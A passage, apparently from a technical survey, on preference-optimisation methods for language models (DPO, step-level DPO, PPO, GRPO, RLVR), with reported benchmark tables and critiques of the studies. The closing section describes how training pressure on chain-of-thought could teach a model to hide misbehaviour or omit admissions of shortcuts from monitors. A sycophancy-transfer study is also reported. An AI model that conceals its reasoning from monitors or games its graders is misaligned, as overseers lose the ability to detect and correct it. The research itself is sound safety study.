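In the pencil solution, the second step has the highest advantage because it raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.80. GPO would keep the first two steps and have the model try the division again, which is where it needs practice. Both solutions contain the critical step, so its terms cancel in the DPO loss, and the model is trained only on what comes after it.

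Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about a related method that compares two candidates at every step. It assumes that the earlier steps and both candidates come from the reference model, and that the advantage determines the preference. The best model under the DPO loss is then also the solution to

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \; e^{A(y_i)/\beta}\right]$$

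where $y_i$ is now a whole step. This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own solutions, with more weight on steps that improve the chance of success. The two agree because these weights reshape the reference distribution just as $e^{r/\beta}$ does in DPO's optimum, with the advantage in place of the reward $r$. For three possible next steps and β = 0.5:

| Next step | Reference probability | Advantage | Weight | Best probability |
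|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | +0.2 | 1.49 | 0.666 |
| B | 0.300 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.268 |
| C | 0.200 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.066 |

The result depends on how the advantage determines the preference. The two optima agree if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the advantage as the reward. A would then beat C with a probability of σ(0.7), or 0.67, so one label in three would have to favour the worse step. Since the chances of success after any two candidate steps differ by at most 1, the better step could never win more than 73% of the time. If the better step always wins, as it would in a dataset that sorts the candidates by advantage, DPO's optimum puts all the probability on A, as in the toy problem of Azar and colleagues.

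The theorem also assumes enough data to cover all the candidates and a model that can represent any distribution. In practice, GPO starts from one selected step and compares complete endings by their answers, so the theorem doesn't describe it. The theorem is more relevant to methods like Step-DPO, where it gives some reason to expect that training on step pairs shifts probability towards steps that help.

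Yu and colleagues tested GPO with five training methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks with each method. With DPO, it rose from 82.4% to 86.8% on 500 MATH problems and from 48.3% to 51.9% on MMLU-Pro. Data preparation took 1.8 times as long. More samples per step improved the results up to about 12, so four were probably too few to find the critical step reliably. Still, people tended to agree with GPO's choice of step. Fifty students each saw five solutions and chose between the critical step and three random ones. Between 44% and 88% of them picked the critical step, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

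The size of the gains is harder to trust. Yu and colleagues give the untrained model a score of 71.6% on the MATH problems, but its developer reports 92.8%, which is higher than any of the trained models scored. Greedy decoding or a length limit may have lowered the untrained model's score, in which case some of the improvement could come from adapting to the test conditions. Yu and colleagues also say the results are averages of three runs, yet every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be unlikely for averages.

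### Plans and long chains of thought

Reasoning models write chains of thought thousands of tokens long. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) examined 100 incorrect chains by hand and found that the position of the first error varied widely. A single judgement on the final answer therefore applies to a lot of irrelevant text.

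They divide the work between a planner, which writes a short description of the next step, including its goal, and an executor, which carries out the step. The executor is the full language model, and the planner is a small set of extra parameters added to it. The planner trains on pairs of descriptions, and the executor trains on pairs of worked steps. After each round, the current model generates new pairs and becomes the new reference model, much as in the iterative method of Pang and colleagues.

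No one reads the steps. To judge a partial solution, a program estimates $g$, the chance that continuations from it will reach the right answer. It keeps a pair if

$$\log g(s_w) - \log g(s_l) > 0.4$$

so the better candidate must have about 1.5 times the chance of the other. Chances of 0.6 and 0.3 pass, while 0.9 and 0.7 don't. The chance before the step plays no part, since it is the same for both candidates.

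Each round uses about 3,000 prompts, with four steps per prompt, two candidates per step and eight continuations per candidate, for a total of about 192,000 continuations. To reduce computation, a model with 1.5 billion parameters writes the continuations for the easier tasks. A statistical method called twisted sequential Monte Carlo weights the continuations using a learned estimate of success, and those with wrong answers get zero weight.

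The threshold is meant to remove unreliable pairs, but it works poorly when success is rare. Suppose both candidates have a true 5% chance of success, and the program estimates it by counting successes in eight attempts each. About 45% of the time, one candidate will have at least one success and the other will have none. Xiong and colleagues replace an estimate of zero with 0.001, so such a pair easily passes the threshold even though its label is due to chance. These errors don't favour either kind of step, so they add noise to training but no consistent bias. Requiring a minimum number of successes would probably remove many of them.

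An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B separates the effect of the planner from that of the step pairs. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic:

| | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Executor only | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Planner and executor | 55.3% | 66.1% |

Step pairs add 7.5 points without the planner and 10.8 with it, much more than the 0.8 and 1.6 points that Lai and colleagues found over DPO in 2024. Longer chains of thought are a plausible reason, because DPO then penalizes more correct text in rejected answers, but the tasks and the way of judging steps also changed, and DPO may have had less tuning. With the executor alone, Step-DPO came close to Group Relative Policy Optimization, which reached 60.0% using only the final answers.

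## 2024 to 2026: comparison with reinforcement learning, and use in released models

In the 2023 experiments, DPO matched or beat PPO on film reviews and summaries. Two groups repeated the comparison in 2024 with larger models and harder tasks. Both found PPO ahead, but by very different amounts.

### DPO against PPO on dialogue and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO with two forms of DPO. Ordinary DPO trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs. In each round of iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a reward model or a program labels them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs.

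PPO did moderately better than DPO on dialogues between people and an assistant. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO and lost 30%, with ties in the rest. Against iterative DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%.

The gap was much wider on programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes its test cases. The table shows results for Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. The model has five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContests problem, it writes 1,000 programs, and ten of those that pass the public tests are then run on hidden tests.

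| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one epoch, the DPO model was writing meaningless snippets of code. Its score of zero shows that plain DPO can break a model, but is little evidence of what a stable run would have achieved. The loss also lacked the supervised term that helped so much in Pang and colleagues' reasoning experiments. Iterative DPO had a different problem on APPS. When none of the model's five samples was correct, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred output, so the model could widen the margin by learning that solution's style.

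PPO needed careful tuning to perform best. With a batch size of 64 and none of the researchers' improvements, it lowered the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, which measure how much better an output did than expected, brought the score back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained one raised it to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even tuned PPO scored slightly below the fine-tuned starting model at all three difficulty levels.

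### Data, algorithm and reward model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the algorithm's effect from that of other factors in preference training. They started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters that averaged 56.8 on their benchmarks, and changed one factor at a time.

| Ingredient | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
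| Preference data, with DPO | From the worst of 14 datasets to the best | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm | From DPO to PPO, on five datasets | 0.7 higher on average |
| Reward model, with PPO | From 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Prompts, with PPO and the larger reward model | Added maths and coding prompts | 62.8 → 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. The worst dataset, votes from the Chatbot Arena website, left the model worse than it was before training, mainly because the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model grades several aspects of each answer separately.

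PPO's lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant and appeared on all five datasets. PPO scored higher on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO-trained models also wrote out their reasoning on maths problems much more often, which may explain part of the gain.

The larger reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models judge answers, against 61.0 for the smaller one, but using it barely changed the trained model's average score. The exception was grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When Ivison and colleagues also took the training prompts from the same maths dataset, accuracy reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training. PPO can use such prompts without anyone labelling answers to them, whereas DPO needs labelled pairs.

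Both studies found a modest advantage for PPO in general conversation, so they conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. The large gap appeared on hard programming problems, where most attempts fail and a program can judge each new attempt almost perfectly.

### What fresh samples add

As Xie and colleagues argued, training on a fixed dataset can leave the model with mistakes that the data never shows.

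Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three outputs, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The only preference pair favours A over B. A model with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 0.9 for C has the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The best RLHF model would never write C, however highly the reward model scored it.

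The example is extreme because real language models give every text some probability, but a weaker version of the problem remains. If C's reference probability were 0.001, nothing in the DPO loss would directly stop it rising to 0.9. Under PPO, the model would soon write C during training, and at a probability of 0.9 the KL penalty would subtract β × log(0.9/0.001) from the reward each time, or 0.68 at β = 0.1. Because PPO uses fresh samples, the penalty and the reward model both apply to what the model currently writes, although PPO can exploit a reward model that scores C wrongly.

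An experiment on safety training with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model shows how much iterative DPO can recover. Helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to a public model, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
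| The same fine-tuning, then iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| The same fine-tuning, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Iterative DPO reached PPO's level of safety in two rounds but remained much less helpful. A reward model labelled the new pairs, so comparing them with the fixed pairs does not isolate the effect of using fresh ones. Removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label from the fixed dataset helped almost as much, raising DPO's safety to 95.8%, although helpfulness fell to −2.86. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less.

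The way pairs are sampled can affect which model is best under the DPO loss, even with unlimited labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that for arbitrary preferences, which need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss has exactly one best model for each way of sampling the pairs. Unlike the best model under IPO, this model generally has no explicit formula, so the effect of repeated rounds is hard to predict.

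### Rewards that a program can check

The code experiments used PPO with a reward of 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a maths problem, the reward is based on comparing the model's final answer with the known one. RLVR became the main way to train reasoning models after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to post-training for reasoning.

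The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. Instead of training PPO's extra network to estimate a baseline, GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token of a correct solution more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. If all eight solutions are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

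For reasoning, this has clear advantages over preference pairs. The samples always come from a recent version of the model. Nobody has to label steps or write solutions, and the model can find its own way to an answer, including long chains of thought in which it checks and corrects itself. JetBrains chose program checks for its language model Mellum 2 because the noise in a trained reward model could dominate the gradient (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

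The main drawback of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the computation it takes, because the model has to generate text throughout training. RLVR also needs answers that a program can check, which essays and research plans don't have. *PaperGym* trains a model to write research plans by having a grader apply a list of criteria, which brings back the risk that the grader is faulty.

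### GRPO with two samples

GRPO raises the likelihood of good outputs and lowers that of bad ones, much as DPO does. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) makes the comparison exact for rewards of 0 and 1, leaving out the clipping that limits each update. If $n_+$ of $K$ solutions are right and $n_-$ are wrong, the update follows

$$\frac{\sqrt{n_+ n_-}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-likelihoods of right and wrong solutions. For one right and one wrong solution, this is $\tfrac12(g_+ - g_-)$. DPO's update for the same pair is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_+ - g_-)$, which has the same direction and differs only in its weight.

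Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) conclude in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is in effect an online form of DPO. If so, GRPO should not need large groups, even though two samples estimate the expected reward very poorly. They compared groups of 2 and 16 samples, using one-eighth as many samples in total for the smaller groups. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition maths problems, averaged over 32 attempts.

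| Model | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 31.8% | 69.3% | 70.2% | 2.1 against 8.5 hours |
| Qwen, 7B | 47.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 2.4 against 9.3 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 65.1% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 7.1 against 38.4 hours |

Across five benchmarks, the smaller groups kept 98.1% of the larger groups' accuracy. That figure overstates how well they did because it includes what the models could already do before training. With smaller groups, the DeepSeek model kept 85% of its improvement on these problems but only 54% on the harder AIME 2025 set, where accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.9%, compared with 27.0% for the larger groups. This is still a good result for so much less computation. It supports the claim that contrast between solutions accounts for most of GRPO's benefit, but the experiment only compared two group sizes and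 did not test DPO.

DPO and GRPO differ in how they weight pairs and where their samples come from. Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted baseline also had the gradient direction $g_+ - g_-$, but it ended up repeating the word "when", so the direction alone does not prevent collapse. DPO avoids that collapse by reducing a pair's weight as the margin grows. GRPO can keep a constant weight because a wrong answer that becomes rare seldom appears in new samples, so training stops lowering its probability. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that two samples include one right and one wrong solution is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 9.5% when it is 0.95. On a fixed dataset, the same update would keep lowering the probability of the same wrong answers indefinitely.

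In practice, the line between fixed and fresh data is less sharp, because programs often use one batch of samples for several updates. Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, interpret a close relative of GRPO as a method that can learn from another model's samples if training limits the updates and controls the mix of data.

An opening step shared by both answers in a single DPO pair gets no push, but a shared step can get one in GRPO. The original GRPO loss averages over the length of each solution, so an opening that two solutions share cancels exactly only if they are equally long. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) analyses a common version that gives every token in the group the same weight. Suppose two of four solutions are right, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If both right solutions and one wrong one begin with the same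 step, that step gets a total push of 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, while the first step of the remaining solution gets −1. The shared step gains because it led to the right answer more often than the group's average. Final answers thus provide some feedback on single steps, without a scorer or a search tree.

### What released models use preference losses for

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning, over several rounds with newly collected preferences. The loss included a supervised term with a weight of 0.2. Meta also masked formatting tokens in both outputs, including the token that ends a reply, because it held that tokens common to both gave the model conflicting goals. A token that opens both outputs cancels in the loss even without masking, but the end token comes after the outputs diverge, so masking it changes the loss.

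The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 later that year, training it with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with log-ratios averaged over length, then RLVR. The institute used the same order for its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports PPO in the last stage for the smaller models and GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO improved a reasoning model using texts that had made it worse in further fine-tuning. The texts were reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model. For DPO, the developers used them as preferred outputs and paired them with much worse responses. They call this approach delta learning because what matters is the difference in quality between the two outputs. Won and colleagues make a similar argument, that preference labels can describe a direction of change.

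The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. The last column comes from continuing reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (maths) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
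| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO added 4.5 points on AIME 2025 and 6.1 on LiveCodeBench, more than the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning did. Both gains are well above the usual variation between repeated tests of one model, which the developers put at about half a point for AIME 2024 and 0.3 for LiveCodeBench. DPO lowered the IFEval score by 3.3 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by more than that. DPO also improved chat, but this gain had disappeared by the end of the longer reinforcement learning run. The developers also report that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

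The contrast can also transfer unwanted traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. In 125,000 of the preference pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the other from Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model had judged another 125,000 pairs. Training on the first kind alone led to more sycophancy than training on the second, plausibly because pairs from two fixed models reward everything that distinguishes the larger one, including unwanted habits.

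Mellum 2 skips the preference stage and goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR with a variant of GRPO. A small research project from the same year, *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026), still trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama with DPO before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Preference loss | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO with a supervised term | None |
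| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO averaged over length | RLVR |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | DPO | RLVR with PPO or GRPO |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DPO on delta-learning pairs | RLVR based on GRPO |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | None | RLVR based on GRPO |

In these open recipes, DPO has gone from the final stage to an optional step before reinforcement learning. But three of the five recipes come from one institute, and closed models may use other methods.

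### Preference pairs for shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often write far more than they need to. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use preference pairs to shorten the text. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and kept only the problems it solved every time. The shortest solution became the preferred output and the longest the dispreferred one. Both are correct, so the model learns only about length and style from each pair. Leaving out harder problems is meant to preserve long reasoning where the model needs it.

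The LCPO loss is ORPO's ranking term without the supervised term, which Hong and colleagues argue hinders learning about length. Training took about 800 pairs and 50 steps.

| Training | MATH-500, accuracy | MATH-500, tokens | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| Supervised, on the short solutions | 91.0% | 3,844 | 89.4% | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
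| SimPO | 91.8% | 3,750 | 92.9% | 1,687 |
| ORPO | 91.2% | 3,137 | 91.4% | 988 |
| LCPO | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

LCPO halved output length on both tests. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 0.8 points, or four questions, which could be due to chance. DPO cut the length by a third or more with almost no loss of accuracy, so much of the benefit comes from the pairs themselves. The size of LCPO's lead is less certain because DPO and SimPO, as Hong and colleagues note, depend heavily on their settings, while LCPO has no constants of its own to tune. Training on a few hundred pairs takes far less data than reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which typically uses tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

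### Monitoring the chain of thought

Developers also read a model's written reasoning, usually with the help of another AI system, to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may reveal things, such as an intention to misbehave, that training rewards the model for hiding in its final output. Rewarding the reasoning itself could teach the model to hide them there too. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI therefore recommended that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Graders had accidentally seen it in some earlier OpenAI runs. OpenAI's analysis found no sign that this had damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally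 grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. In OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at current scale did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor, and models that thought longer tended to be easier to monitor. Preference losses can put more direct pressure on the reasoning, because step pairs and pairs of complete reasoning texts train the model on its exact wording. If the judge marks down a step that admits to taking a shortcut, the model may learn to leave out the admission and still take the shortcut. Pairs chosen only for length avoid that incentive but may leave a monitor with less to read.
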